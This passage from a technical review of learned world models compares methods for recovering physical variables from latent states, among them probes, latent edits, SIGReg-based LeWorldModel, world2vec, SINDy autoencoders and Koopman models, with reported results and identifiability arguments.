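A probe can therefore fail even when the information is present. The information may be in another layer or another part of the latent state, in a form the probe cannot read, or too faint to detect. In one of Vakalis's models, the linear probe for a hidden parameter scored about −0.03 on the route that infers it from responses to actions, but that route still slightly improved the model's predictions.

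The opposite case, in which a probe reads a property well but the model's predictions misuse it, is more dangerous for anyone who relies on the probe as a monitor. Tan and colleagues trained a version of their model with extra targets to make mass, drag and stiffness easy to read. On glides, a probe could then read drag almost perfectly, but the predicted distance grew with drag when it should have shrunk. For mass, the probe's R² at the start of a push rose from 0.10 to 0.48. Yet the predicted effect of the push depended on mass only 23% as strongly as in the simulator, and the overall error in that prediction did not improve (0.72 against 0.68). A display connected to this probe could show a roughly correct mass while the planner relied on forecasts that depended too weakly on it.

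Most of that error seems to come from how the model learns to forecast. Tan and colleagues froze this version of the model and trained new prediction networks on its latent states. Networks trained to predict future latent states had an error of 0.34 on the effect of a push, while those trained to predict the effect itself had an error of 0.19.

Comparing slopes requires a simulator in which the researcher can vary the true parameter. Editing the latent state tests more directly whether the model uses the encoded information, because nothing in the world changes and any difference in the forecast must come from the edit. The result is convincing only if the edit produces the specific future that the new value implies and an unrelated edit of the same size does not.

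### Editing four directions in a state of 192 numbers

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, apply this stricter test to a model that predicts the motion of two discs bouncing around a square arena. The model has a latent state of 192 numbers, and its inputs are slightly noisy positions and velocities rather than images. Half of its training examples are trajectories altered so that one velocity suddenly changes.

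The method has five steps.

1. Take a trajectory and a copy in which one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity changes at step 7. Run the model on both and subtract one latent state from the other. The difference is how the model's own state changes when it observes the new velocity.
2. Collect 1,024 of these differences and use a singular value decomposition to find the r directions that capture most of them. Call the matrix of these directions U.
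3. Fit a linear rule, with a constant term, that predicts the r coefficients c from the discs' current positions and velocities and the requested change.
4. For a new trajectory, compute c and replace the latent state z with z + Uc, once.
5. Roll the model forward 12 steps without any further observations and compare the result with a simulation of the changed trajectory.

Liu and Chen tried values of r from 1 to 32. One and two directions were not enough, and four was the smallest number that passed. An edit can change four velocities (two for each of the two discs), so we would expect to need about four directions if the model responds to each velocity in a roughly constant way.

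They then fixed every setting and trained three new models. A model passed if at least 80% of its edited rollouts met all the accuracy limits, both in trajectories with contact and in those without.

| New model | Rollouts that passed, no contact | Rollouts that passed, contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three models passed, which met the criterion set in advance. However, the accuracy limits are fairly loose. Without contact, the edited velocity could be off by about 0.14 to 0.16 and still pass, while the edits were 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264. A model with no edit could therefore meet that limit for the two smaller sizes, so the controls matter more than the percentages. Random edits of the same size failed in all three models, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or made at the wrong time also failed to produce the intended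 future.

The rule also worked in cases it had not been fitted to. The directions and coefficients from step 7 passed the same two-out-of-three test when Liu and Chen reused them unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9. The rule had been fitted only to single changes, but when they changed both velocities of one disc together, it succeeded in 90% of cases, compared with 97% when the model observed the new velocities.

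Liu and Chen fitted a linear approximation to one step of the transition function and found that 97 to 98% of the edit's effect had left the four directions after that step. A change made along these directions therefore spreads through the whole latent state. The model does not run on four hidden variables, and a person who watched only those four numbers could not follow the rollout.

Edits to positions failed. The edited rollouts met the accuracy limits, which alone would have looked like a success, but rollouts with no edit or a random edit met them too, so the test could not show that the intended edit had any effect.

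### The names have to come first

Even the successful edits depended on physical labels. Liu and Chen built their pairs by changing labeled velocities, and their rule needs the true positions and velocities as inputs. The singular value decomposition finds directions without labels, but they applied it to differences produced by those velocity changes. Every newly trained model also needs its own directions and rule, as we would expect from the change-of-coordinates argument.

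The other studies took their probe labels from a game's memory, a simulator or a force sensor. Chen and colleagues' videos of a lava lamp and a fire have no such labels, because nobody knows which variables to measure. Even when some variables are known, probes can miss others. Successful probes for mass, drag and stiffness would not reveal an unmeasured fourth property that also affects the motion, such as an off-centre weight.

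## LeWorldModel and world2vec: constraining the statistics of the latent state

Identifiability theory is the study of when training can recover the true variables without the labels that probes need. It starts from a negative result about independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent sources from recordings that mix them, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. ICA works when the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian (its values follow a bell curve). In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that it fails for arbitrary nonlinear mixing because, without further assumptions, many different sets of independent variables can explain the same recordings.

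A swirl that Klindt and colleagues use in their tests illustrates the problem. Two independent variables that each follow a standard bell curve form a round cloud of points when plotted against each other. The swirl turns each point about the centre by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre, so a point at distance 0.5 turns by 90 degrees and a point at distance 1 by 180. The cloud looks exactly as it did before, and the new coordinates are again two independent bell-curve variables, but each is a mixture of the original two. It is therefore impossible to tell from separate snapshots, however many there are, which pair is the true one.

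Consecutive states usually lie close together but at slightly different distances from the centre, so the swirl turns them by different angles and moves them apart. A training method that uses the order of the snapshots to keep consecutive latent states close together will therefore tend to undo the swirl.

### LeWorldModel: prediction plus a round cloud

LeWorldModel adds a single penalty, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), to the latent-prediction loss, with a weight of 0.1. The penalty pushes the encoded states in each training batch towards a round Gaussian cloud, in which every direction follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It does the same job as the space-filling penalty for the pendulum videos, with a different target shape. Maes and colleagues compute it in three steps:

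1. Draw 1,024 random directions in the latent space.
2. Project the encoded states onto each direction, which gives a list of single numbers u.
3. Measure how far each list is from a standard bell curve, and average the result over all directions.

The third step compares the average of e^(itu) with e^(−t²/2), its value for a standard bell curve, at several values of t. At t = 1 the bell curve gives about 0.61. If the encoder has collapsed, all the u are equal and the average has size 1 at every t, so the penalty is large. Checking one direction at a time is enough in principle, because a distribution that matches a standard bell curve in every direction must be the round Gaussian.

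The method works well on some control tasks. In Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials, compared with 78% for PLDM, an earlier model of the same type with seven loss terms. The probe results were more mixed. The table shows the correlation between the probe's output and the true value, first for Push-T and then for a task in which a robot arm moves a cube.

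| Quantity | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T: agent's position | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Push-T: block's position | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Push-T: block's angle | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| Cube: cube's position | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Cube: gripper's position | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Cube: gripper's rotation | 0.124 | 0.213 |
| Cube: joint velocities | 0.095 | 0.386 |

The velocities are missing because LeWorldModel encodes one frame at a time. Its transition function receives the latent states of up to three frames and can infer motion from their differences, but a monitor that reads a single latent state cannot. The gripper's rotation, however, is visible in every frame, and a nonlinear probe recovered it with a correlation of 0.917 from DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained image network as its encoder. SIGReg keeps the latent states spread out, but it does not determine which visible properties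 they encode.

LeWorldModel did worse than both of these rivals on the simplest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg is poorly suited to such a simple world, because it pushes 192 latent numbers to vary independently when two numbers describe the state. A linear probe still recovered the dot's position with a correlation of 0.996, so the poor planning does not come from missing information.

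### Why a noisy Gaussian world fixes the latent state up to a rotation

Klindt and colleagues analyse LeJEPA, a method for learning image representations, and two of them had designed SIGReg for it. LeJEPA has no transition function. It trains the encoder to give consecutive observations similar latent states, while SIGReg keeps the distribution of latent states close to an isotropic Gaussian.

Let s be the list of true variables and z the latent state that the encoder gives to an observation of s. The theorem assumes that the true variables are independent, that each follows a standard bell curve, and that all of them move by the same noisy rule,

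s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh bell-curve noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between one step and the next. It also assumes that z has as many numbers as s and is exactly Gaussian. The average of ‖z′ − z‖² is then smallest if and only if z = Qs, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection. (In the team's own notation, this is h(z) = Qz.)

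The proof splits each latent number into parts of increasing degree, using the Hermite polynomials s, s² − 1, s³ − 3s and so on. These are uncorrelated with each other when s follows a bell curve. Noise weakens the higher degrees faster. For the quadratic part, the average next value given s is

ρ²s² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(s² − 1),

so its correlation across a step is ρ², where the linear part has ρ. In general, the part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ, and parts of different degrees do not correlate across a step. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the shares of a latent number's variance at each degree, its total correlation is

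w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

Suppose ρ = 0.9. A linear latent number then has a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive steps. If 20% of its variance comes from a quadratic term and the rest is linear, the correlation is 0.8·0.9 + 0.2·0.81 = 0.882. Since the number has variance 1, its average squared change per step is 2 minus twice the correlation, which is 0.2 for the linear version and 0.236 for the version with the quadratic term. Training therefore favors the linear version, and the same holds when any higher-degree terms are mixed in. Once every latent number is linear in s, the matrix relating them to s must be orthogonal, because the latent numbers must be uncorrelated and have variance 1.

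The team also proved a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, stable statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian variables allow this guarantee. This is immediate under the full SIGReg requirement, because if z is Gaussian and z = Qs, then s is a rotation of z and must be Gaussian too. Their proof covers a weaker requirement, that the latent numbers be uncorrelated with variance 1. Training then selects the function of s that changes most slowly. That function either always increases or always decreases with s, but it is linear only if the slope of log p(s) is linear in s, where p is the probability density, and only a Gaussian has this property. For other distributions, training recovers an unevenly stretched version of the variable.

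Klindt and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. They took some textbook results as given, including the Hermite correlations above.

### What a rotation still mixes

The latent state can still be any rotation of the true state, but a linear probe can recover every true variable from it, as on the toy pendulum. In the ideal case, two labelled states would be enough to work out the rotation for a pendulum, which has two variables. Planning also still works because rotations preserve distances, so the actions that bring the latent state closest to a goal also bring the true state closest to it.

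But each latent number can still mix position with speed. For example, if the pendulum's angle and speed are measured in standard deviations, the first latent number could be 0.8·angle + 0.6·speed. A value of 1 could then mean that the pendulum is at rest at an angle of 1.25, or that it is passing its lowest point at a speed of 1.67. SIGReg cannot rule out this mixing, because a round cloud of latent states keeps the same shape when it is rotated.

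A rotation can also make independent variables look connected. Take two variables that shrink by factors of 0.9 and 0.5 at each step without influencing each other. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives new variables p and q, which follow the rule p′ = 0.7p − 0.2q and q′ = 0.7q − 0.2p. Someone reading this rule would conclude that each variable influences the other.

### Uneven rates, unrepresentative data and missing noise

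The theorem's assumptions are strict, and Klindt and colleagues tested several of them. The variables must change at similar rates. If a slow variable has a step correlation of 0.95 and a fast one 0.88, the squared part of the slow variable has a correlation of 0.95² = 0.90, which is higher than the fast variable's. The encoder then uses a latent number for the square of the slow variable and drops the fast one, as the team saw in experiments. In the continuous-time version of the theory, the fastest variable may change at most twice as fast as the slowest.

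Extra latent dimensions cause a milder problem. In a test with two true variables and a swirl, the encoder filled the extra dimensions with nonlinear functions of those two variables. A linear probe could still recover the true variables from the latent state, but a linear function of the true variables explained only 61 to 73% of the variation in the latent state.

The team also trained encoders on images of the reacher arm. When the joint angles were drawn from the theorem's Gaussian process, linear probes reached an R² of 0.95. In episodes from a trained agent, the wrist angle clustered around two positions, and training on consecutive frames gave an R² of only 0.71 for the shoulder and −0.03 for the wrist. Using pairs of frames eight steps apart raised these to 0.80 and 0.78. Klindt and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data by something close to a random walk. That may be hard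 on a real robot, because random movements can damage the machine or take a long time to cover the useful states.

Their error bound helps to explain why consecutive frames do badly. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds the best linear solution, and ε the distance of the latent covariance from that of a round cloud. In a Gaussian world, the average squared distance between z and some Qs is then at most

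D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

For an excess loss of 0.001, D is about 0.006 when ρ = 0.9 but 0.5 when ρ = 0.999. If consecutive states are almost identical, a badly distorted encoding barely increases the loss. The agent's consecutive frames had step correlations of 0.999 or higher.

LeWorldModel also differs from the theorem in that it trains a transition function. Klindt and colleagues have no proof for that case and warn that a flexible predictor could absorb a distorted encoding. This did not happen in their Gaussian tests, where recovery was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a neural network. By the Hermite argument, this may be because noise leaves even the best predictor with an error of at least 1 − (w₁ρ² + w₂ρ⁴ + …) in each latent number. In the example with ρ = 0.9, this minimum error is 0.19 for the linear version and 0.22 for the one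 with a quadratic part.

This preference depends entirely on the noise. The simulated pendulum, cart-pole and reacher have none, because the current state and the action determine the next state exactly. Random actions do not add noise, because the transition function receives them as input. Any invertible encoding can therefore reach zero prediction error. If the true variables are Gaussian, the swirl also leaves SIGReg unchanged, so neither term of LeWorldModel's loss distinguishes the swirled state from the true one. Removing the transition function would not help. A frictionless pendulum's energy never changes, so a latent number that depends only on the energy has zero loss under LeJEPA's rule, while one that encodes the angle does not.

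In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) used 71 simulated chaotic systems to test how noise affects the latent state. They scrambled the true variables of each system with a random invertible network and trained a model on the result. Without noise, a linear map from the latent state recovered the true variables with a median R² of about 0.8. When the team added random disturbances to the systems themselves, which makes prediction harder, the R² rose with the size of the disturbances, to 0.98 at the highest level.

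### world2vec: longer rollouts and rates of change

For control tasks, Schmidt and colleagues kept the idea of constraining the latent distribution and changed how the transition function learns. Their model, world2vec, encodes three frames at a time, so velocity can enter the latent state. The transition function F outputs a rate of change, and the next latent state is

ẑ_{j+1} = ẑ_j + Δt · F(ẑ_j, a_j),

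where Δt is the time between frames. Training rolls this rule forward for 10 to 40 steps and penalises the squared distance from the encoded truth at every step. To prevent collapse, one version uses SIGReg. The other uses a contrastive penalty, which pushes each encoded state away from the encodings of randomly chosen observations.

Both changes address weaknesses of one-step training. Longer rollouts train the encoder more strongly to represent velocity, as in PokeWorld. Predicting rates of change helps because consecutive states are nearly equal. A network that outputs the whole next state must copy the current one very accurately before it can model the small difference, whereas world2vec copies it automatically.

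The team trained world2vec on 200,000 frames per task, collected with random actions and without rewards. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from rewards over up to a million steps of interaction. In the table, agreement and LRC are averages over the three tasks, and the maximum reward is 1,000.

| Model | Agreement between runs | LRC at 1 second | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | Cart-pole reward |
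| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | 43.4% | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 87.5% | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | 99.5% | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| One-step baseline, SIGReg | 77.4% | 37.4% | 12 | 87 | 201 |
| One-step baseline, contrastive | 88.3% | 51.2% | 3 | 104 | 154 |
| world2vec, SIGReg | 96.9% | 96.1% | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| world2vec, contrastive | 95.5% | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

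World2vec reached a one-second LRC of 96–98%, compared with 37–51% for the small one-step models that the team built as baselines. Much of this gain came from longer training rollouts. On cart-pole, LRC was 0% for both versions after one-step training, and 89% and 95% after 40-step training. Rates of change mainly helped the contrastive version. With 32 latent numbers and 20-step training, they raised its average LRC from 51% to 94%, but raised the SIGReg version's only from 90% to 92%.

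The control results are good for a model trained without rewards, but the planner received images of the goal, and for reacher the team calculated which arm position would put the tip on the target. The SIGReg version's pendulum reward also varied widely between training runs.

Both versions failed on cart-pole from images, despite their high LRC. In the SIGReg version, a nonlinear probe recovered only 39% of the variation in the physical state. The rollouts therefore tracked a latent state that had lost much of the information about the physical state, which LRC does not detect. To detect this loss, Schmidt and colleagues also measure how often the predicted latent state lies closer to the correct future encoding than to any of 512 others. On cart-pole, this happened only about 40% of the time.

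The same method did solve cart-pole when the team replaced the images with scrambled measurements of position and angle. Rewards were about 850 with one scrambling layer and 700 with five. The failure with images is therefore probably due more to the difficulty of extracting the state from pixels than to the difficulty of learning the dynamics.

### Agreement between training runs

If two training runs each recover a rotation of the true variables, a linear map must turn one run's latent state into the other's. Schmidt and colleagues fit a linear map plus a constant shift between pairs of runs and report its R² as consistency. These R² values are the agreement figures in the table.

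With high consistency, an engineer could reuse a linear probe on another trained model by fitting a linear map between the two models, without collecting new labels. DreamerV3's consistency of 43.4% is too low for this to be practical, although its runs may still encode the same information in forms that only a nonlinear map can match.

LeWorldModel has the highest consistency and the lowest LRC because the two scores test different parts of the model. Consistency compares encoders from different runs, so a high score does not show that the shared encoding is complete or that the transition function is accurate. LeWorldModel's encoder receives single frames, so two runs can agree almost perfectly on the visible positions while both leave out velocity. LRC also depends on the transition function, which learned to predict only one step ahead.

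LeWorldModel had a much higher LRC in the earlier cart-pole test, but that test used rollouts of only 10 steps that started nearly motionless. The newer test covers a full second, and its episodes start with the pole at any angle, rotating at up to 10 radians per second.

The zero for reacher is partly an artefact, because that model was trained on a different dataset. When Schmidt and colleagues retrained it on their own reacher data, its LRC rose to 95.2% and its consistency was 99.7%. It then reached only 14.7% of goals 25 steps away, compared with 81.6% for the version trained on the original data. They suspect that the planner tries action sequences leading to states rarely seen under random actions, where the transition function is unreliable. A model can therefore be consistent between runs and accurate on test recordings but still work poorly for planning.

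### Separate coordinates from a frozen video model

Other assumptions can remove the rotation. Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, start from a diffusion model that already generates video frames. They freeze it and train only a small map from its internal representation to a new latent state z. Under their assumptions, each latent number depends on exactly one true variable:

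z_i = φ_i(s_j),

where every i has a different j and φ_i is an invertible function. The remaining freedom is to reorder the variables and to rescale or bend each one separately. One latent number could be the cube of a speed, but it could not mix speed with position.

The extra information comes from a known context, such as the time period of a recording or the control signal. Suppose random pushes disturb the pendulum's angle more in one period and its speed more in another. A latent number that depends only on the angle is then disturbed mainly in the first period, while one that mixes angle and speed is disturbed in both. The small map is trained by contrastive learning, for instance by classifying which period an observation came from. The guarantee requires that the context affect the variables in sufficiently varied ways, and that the variables' next values be statistically independent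 given the current state and the context.

When each latent number represents a single variable, the latent state also preserves which variables influence which. If the cup's position does not affect the knife's, the corresponding latent numbers do not affect each other in that direction either, even if each is a nonlinear function of the position it represents. Sandilya and colleagues use this to identify the influences by checking how each predicted latent number responds to small changes in the others. They recovered the exact pattern of influences for a simulated falling body. For a simulated two-legged robot, their learned dynamics predicted the direction and timing of responses to control disturbances left out of training.

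The evidence for the separation is weaker than the theorem. Sandilya and colleagues report near-perfect "blockwise" recovery, meaning that groups of latent numbers match groups of true variables. They note that the method may recover mixtures within a group when the assumptions hold only approximately. A block containing an object's position and speed could get a perfect score even if each of its numbers mixed the two.

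## SINDy autoencoders and Koopman models: requiring a short equation or a linear rule

SIGReg and similar penalties constrain how latent states are distributed, but the transition function remains a neural network that nobody can read. Other methods constrain the rule itself. For small swings, the toy pendulum follows a rule with two terms:

rate of change of angle = speed
rate of change of speed = −angle

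If w = speed + 5·angle² replaces the speed, the same motion needs five terms:

rate of change of angle = w − 5·angle²
rate of change of w = −angle + 10·angle·w − 50·angle³

Both versions predict the same frames, but a training method that penalises extra terms has a reason to prefer the speed to w.

### SINDy: a short equation for measured variables

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) searches for short equations in variables that someone has already measured. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, assume that most physical laws have only a few terms, and write

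ẋ = Θ(x)Ξ.

Here ẋ lists the variables' rates of change, and Θ(x) is a library of candidate terms such as 1, x₁, x₁x₂, x₁² and sin x₁. Ξ is a table of coefficients that should be sparse (mostly zero). The algorithm fits all the coefficients by least squares, sets those below a threshold to zero, refits the rest, and repeats until the list of remaining terms stops changing. For the toy pendulum, a library of all terms up to second order gives 12 coefficients, of which only two should remain nonzero.

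One test used the Lorenz system, three equations that describe simplified atmospheric convection and produce chaotic motion. SINDy picked the correct terms from a library of terms up to fifth order, and its coefficients were within 0.03% of the true values.

The equation SINDy finds depends on which states the data cover. In a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, Brunton and colleagues recovered the correct quadratic terms when the data included the approach to the final, regular flow. Without that approach, SINDy returned cubic terms, which fit the final flow but are wrong elsewhere.

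### Learning the coordinates together with the equation

SINDy cannot work directly on video because pixels do not follow a short equation. Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, therefore trained an encoder h and a decoder d together with the table Ξ. With z = h(x), their loss is

‖x − d(z)‖² + λ₁‖ẋ − d′(z)·Θ(z)Ξ‖² + λ₂‖h′(x)·ẋ − Θ(z)Ξ‖² + λ₃‖Ξ‖₁,

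where h′ and d′ are the matrices of derivatives of the encoder and decoder. The first term is the reconstruction error of the current observation. In the λ₁ term, the decoder's derivatives turn the rates of change given by the equation into rates of change of the pixels, for comparison with the measured ones. The λ₂ term makes the same comparison in latent units. The λ₃ term adds up the absolute sizes of the coefficients, which pushes them towards zero.

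Shrinking the latent state reduces the λ₂ term, just as it reduces the latent-prediction loss, but it does not reduce the λ₁ term. The weight λ₁ was larger than λ₂ in all three tests, and λ₂ was zero for the Lorenz system.

Every 500 passes through the data, the method permanently deletes all coefficients below 0.1. It finally trains for another 1,000 passes with only the surviving terms and without the λ₃ penalty, which would leave the coefficients too small. Champion and colleagues trained ten models per system, each starting from different random weights.

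| System | Input | Latent numbers | Equations found in ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lorenz | 128 numbers | 3 | 7 terms (the correct number) in two runs, 10 or 11 in three, 15 or more in five |
| Reaction-diffusion spiral | images of 100 by 100 pixels | 2 | nonlinear oscillation in six, linear oscillation in three, three terms in one |
| Pendulum | images of 51 by 51 pixels | 1 | correct equation in five, linear oscillation in one, two terms in four |

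The better of the two seven-term Lorenz models does not look like the textbook equations at first. Champion and colleagues rescaled its second and third variables, flipped the sign of the second and shifted the third. The middle column below shows the resulting equations.

| Equation found | Rewritten | Textbook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ż₁ = −10.0z₁ − 10.9z₂ | ż₁ = −10.0z₁ + 10.0z₂ | ż₁ = −10z₁ + 10z₂ |
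| ż₂ = −0.9z₂ + 9.6z₁z₃ | ż₂ = 27.7z₁ − 0.9z₂ − 5.5z₁z₃ | ż₂ = 28z₁ − z₂ − z₁z₃ |
| ż₃ = −7.1 − 2.7z₃ − 3.1z₁z₂ | ż₃ = −2.7z₃ + 5.5z₁z₂ | ż₃ = −2.67z₃ + z₁z₂ |

Multiplying all three rewritten variables by 5.5 turns both coefficients of 5.5 into 1, and the equations then closely match the textbook ones. Shifting z₃ replaces a constant in the third equation with a z₁ term in the second. Both versions have seven terms, so counting terms doesn't favor either. In this example, we can still reorder the variables, rescale them, flip their signs, and shift one of them.

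This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because a linear encoder could have recovered the true variables. Each observation is a sum of six fixed patterns, weighted by the three Lorenz variables and their cubes. The patterns are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of the observation's 128 numbers gives each true variable exactly. The models with ten terms also had slightly lower errors than those with seven, so choosing by accuracy alone would have selected the wrong equation. When Champion and colleagues tested starting states outside the training range, the relative error in the observations' rates of change rose from 0.02% to 12.6%.

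The spiral wave has no textbook equation in two variables, although two oscillating patterns approximate its motion. The linear and nonlinear equations had similar errors. The data came from a single starting state, so they probably covered little more than one closed loop in the latent space, and many rules produce the same motion around one loop. More starting states might have distinguished the linear equations from the nonlinear ones, as the approach to the final flow did for the cylinder.

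For the pendulum, the model has one latent number z, and the equation gives its acceleration. This prevents z from mixing angle and speed, because the speed is by definition the rate of change of z. Five runs found the true law, z̈ = −sin z. This equation also fixes the units of z, because the library contained sin z but not rescaled versions such as sin 2z. If z were in degrees, the one-term rule would no longer hold. Only the sign of the angle and whether it is measured from the bottom or the top remain free, which is a far stronger result than recovering the whole state up to a rotation. However, this result depends on a library that contained the right function and on the choice to predict acceleration.

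The linear oscillation found in one run is not the pendulum's law written in other coordinates. A pendulum takes longer to complete larger swings, while a linear oscillator takes the same time for swings of any size, and a change of coordinates cannot alter how long a swing takes.

This approach needs nearly noise-free data because its loss uses rates of change, and estimating these from noisy measurements magnifies the noise. *Ensemble-SINDy* makes the basic SINDy algorithm more robust to noise by combining fits to many resampled versions of the data. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) builds noise removal into the autoencoder.

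### 71 chaotic systems behind a scrambling network

Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on a harder problem in 2026. They compared world2vec's usual neural transition function with a SINDy version, whose rates of change are sums of polynomial terms, on the 71 scrambled chaotic systems described earlier. Each observation had 50 numbers. At the highest noise level, the random disturbances over one typical period of a system add up to about as much as its variables normally vary.

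The table shows how well an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) recovered the true variables from the latent state. Values are approximate median R² over all systems.

| Transition function | No disturbances | Strongest disturbances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SINDy polynomials | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| Neural network | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| None (predicts no change) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Most of the recovery seems to come from the noise rather than the polynomial rule, since the neural network did at least as well at both ends of the range. The polynomial rule could have helped, because a distorted encoding usually turns a polynomial rule into one that the library cannot express. The SINDy version has the advantage of producing an equation with almost no loss of accuracy.

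That equation is not readable straight away. An affine map turns any polynomial rule into another of the same degree, so the library leaves this freedom untouched. Sprott A, the system whose equation Schmidt and colleagues display, has only five terms:

ẋ = y
ẏ = −x + yz
ż = 1 − y²

The same law, written in an arbitrary affine mixture of x, y and z, can have up to 30 terms, filling the whole coefficient table. The penalty on coefficient sizes could in principle favour the shorter version, but the team gave it a very small weight and deleted no terms during training.

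To display the equation, they fitted an affine map from the latent state to the true state, rewrote the equation in the true coordinates, and removed terms with coefficients below 0.1. Getting this short form requires knowing the true variables, so a scientist studying an unknown system would instead have to search for a map that makes the equation short.

Sprott A also shows the method near its best. The team ranked the systems by how well their SINDy models predicted 50 steps ahead, kept the top ten, and chose the one whose three training runs agreed best on the coefficients. This selection was not circular, because it did not use the true state. The team also told each model in advance whether the true equations were quadratic or cubic.

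### Koopman models: a linear rule in new coordinates

Training can also require the transition rule to be linear, z′ = Kz, where K is a fixed matrix. The theory goes back to 1931, when B. O. Koopman proposed following functions of the state instead of the state itself. For any function g of the state, 𝒦g is the function that gives the value g will have one step later. The operation 𝒦 is linear even if the system is not, because the later value of g₁ + g₂ is the sum of the two later values. But in general it acts on infinitely many functions.

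For some systems, a few functions are enough. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Koopman Invariant Subspaces and Finite Linear Representations of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, give the example

ẋ₁ = μx₁
ẋ₂ = λ(x₂ − x₁²).

The square makes the second equation nonlinear. If we treat x₁² as a third variable, x₃, its rate of change is 2x₁·ẋ₁ = 2μx₃, and the second equation becomes ẋ₂ = λx₂ − λx₃. All three equations are then linear and exact.

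Lusch, Kutz and Brunton (2018), in *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics*, trained an encoder to find such functions. Their loss combines the reconstruction error with two prediction errors over many steps. One is the difference between Kᵐz and the encoding of the state m steps later, and the other is the difference between the decoded Kᵐz and that state itself. In their main examples, the encoder received the true state variables, so they did not test whether the method works from images.

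As with the smooth variables from the pendulum videos, an engineer can use the eigenvalues of the learned rule without having names for the variables. The eigenvalues show whether disturbances die out and how fast. For the system above with μ = −0.05 and λ = −1, the model found the correct values, with which one part of the motion halves every 14 units of time and another every 0.7. A pair of complex eigenvalues, μ ± iω, describes an oscillation with frequency ω whose amplitude grows if μ is positive and shrinks if μ is negative.

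As on the toy pendulum, the linear requirement still allows any invertible linear map of the latent variables. Restricting K to separate blocks, one for each real eigenvalue or complex pair, removes most of the mixing between blocks. Some nonlinear freedom remains, because in the example x₁³ also follows a linear rule, with eigenvalue 3μ instead of μ. An encoder that used x₁³ in place of x₁ would lose no information, but the decay would appear three times too fast. Linearity alone does not guarantee the correct eigenvalue, although Lusch and colleagues did recover it in their test.

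### Systems that a finite linear rule cannot represent

The pendulum does not fit this scheme because wider swings take longer. A swing that reaches 90 degrees takes about 18% longer than a very small one, and the swings in between cover every duration in that range. Under a fixed matrix, the latent state is a sum of oscillations with a fixed, finite set of frequencies. It can repeat in step with the pendulum only if those frequencies are whole multiples of the swing's frequency. For almost every swing, none of them are, so the latent state would have to stay constant and could not show where the pendulum is.

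A finite linear rule also cannot reproduce chaotic systems such as Lorenz's, because under such a rule, motion that stays within bounds can only settle down or follow a combination of steady oscillations. Brunton and colleagues also argue that no finite linear model containing the original variables can represent a system with several separate resting states, because a linear system has only one. Their argument needs a further condition, since a matrix with an eigenvalue of zero has a line of resting states. They add that a linear description may still exist for all the states that lead to one resting state.

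Lusch and colleagues modeled the pendulum with a second network that computes the frequency from the latent state's distance to the origin. As the pendulum swings, the latent state moves around a nearly perfect circle at a speed that depends on the radius. Their first version did not impose this radial symmetry, and training "did not converge to a unique and interpretable solution".

The latent point's distance from the origin follows the pendulum's energy, and its position on the circle shows how far through the swing the pendulum is. So even with the symmetry, the two latent numbers are not the pendulum's angle and speed. A swirl, which rotates each circle by a different amount, is also still possible because it leaves the circles and the speeds around them unchanged. The same direction from the origin can therefore mean the lowest point of the swing at one energy and the turning point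 at another.

With the frequency network, the rule is linear along each swing of the pendulum but changes with the swing's energy, so a reader needs a curve of frequency against energy instead of one number. Such curves can still be informative. In a three-variable model of flow past a cylinder, the learned frequency was almost constant, as it should be, while the damping changed sign at the amplitude of the regular flow. Smaller oscillations therefore grow towards that flow and larger ones shrink towards it.

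### Actions whose effect depends little on the state

Short equations and fixed matrices are strict requirements. Saanum, Dayan and Schulz (2024), in *Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models*, propose a milder one: an action should change the latent state in nearly the same way wherever it is taken. Their model, PLSM, first computes a short message m from the latent state and the action, then predicts the change from the message and the action alone. The loss is

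‖h(x′) − (z + g(m, a))‖² + β‖m‖²,

where g predicts the change and β sets the strength of the penalty. Sending information about the state through m has a cost, so the model does it only where this improves the prediction enough. For an object in a walled square, "move right" can be the same step everywhere except at the wall. Like other latent-prediction losses, this one needs a separate safeguard against collapse.

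Saanum and colleagues added the constraint to several existing agents. It improved the results of TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, on four of five control tasks. Across 26 Atari games, it raised the SPR agent's average score from 61.5% to 67.1% of human-level performance, although scores on some games fell. Long-range latent prediction improved on five of six datasets, most in grid worlds where each action moves one object.

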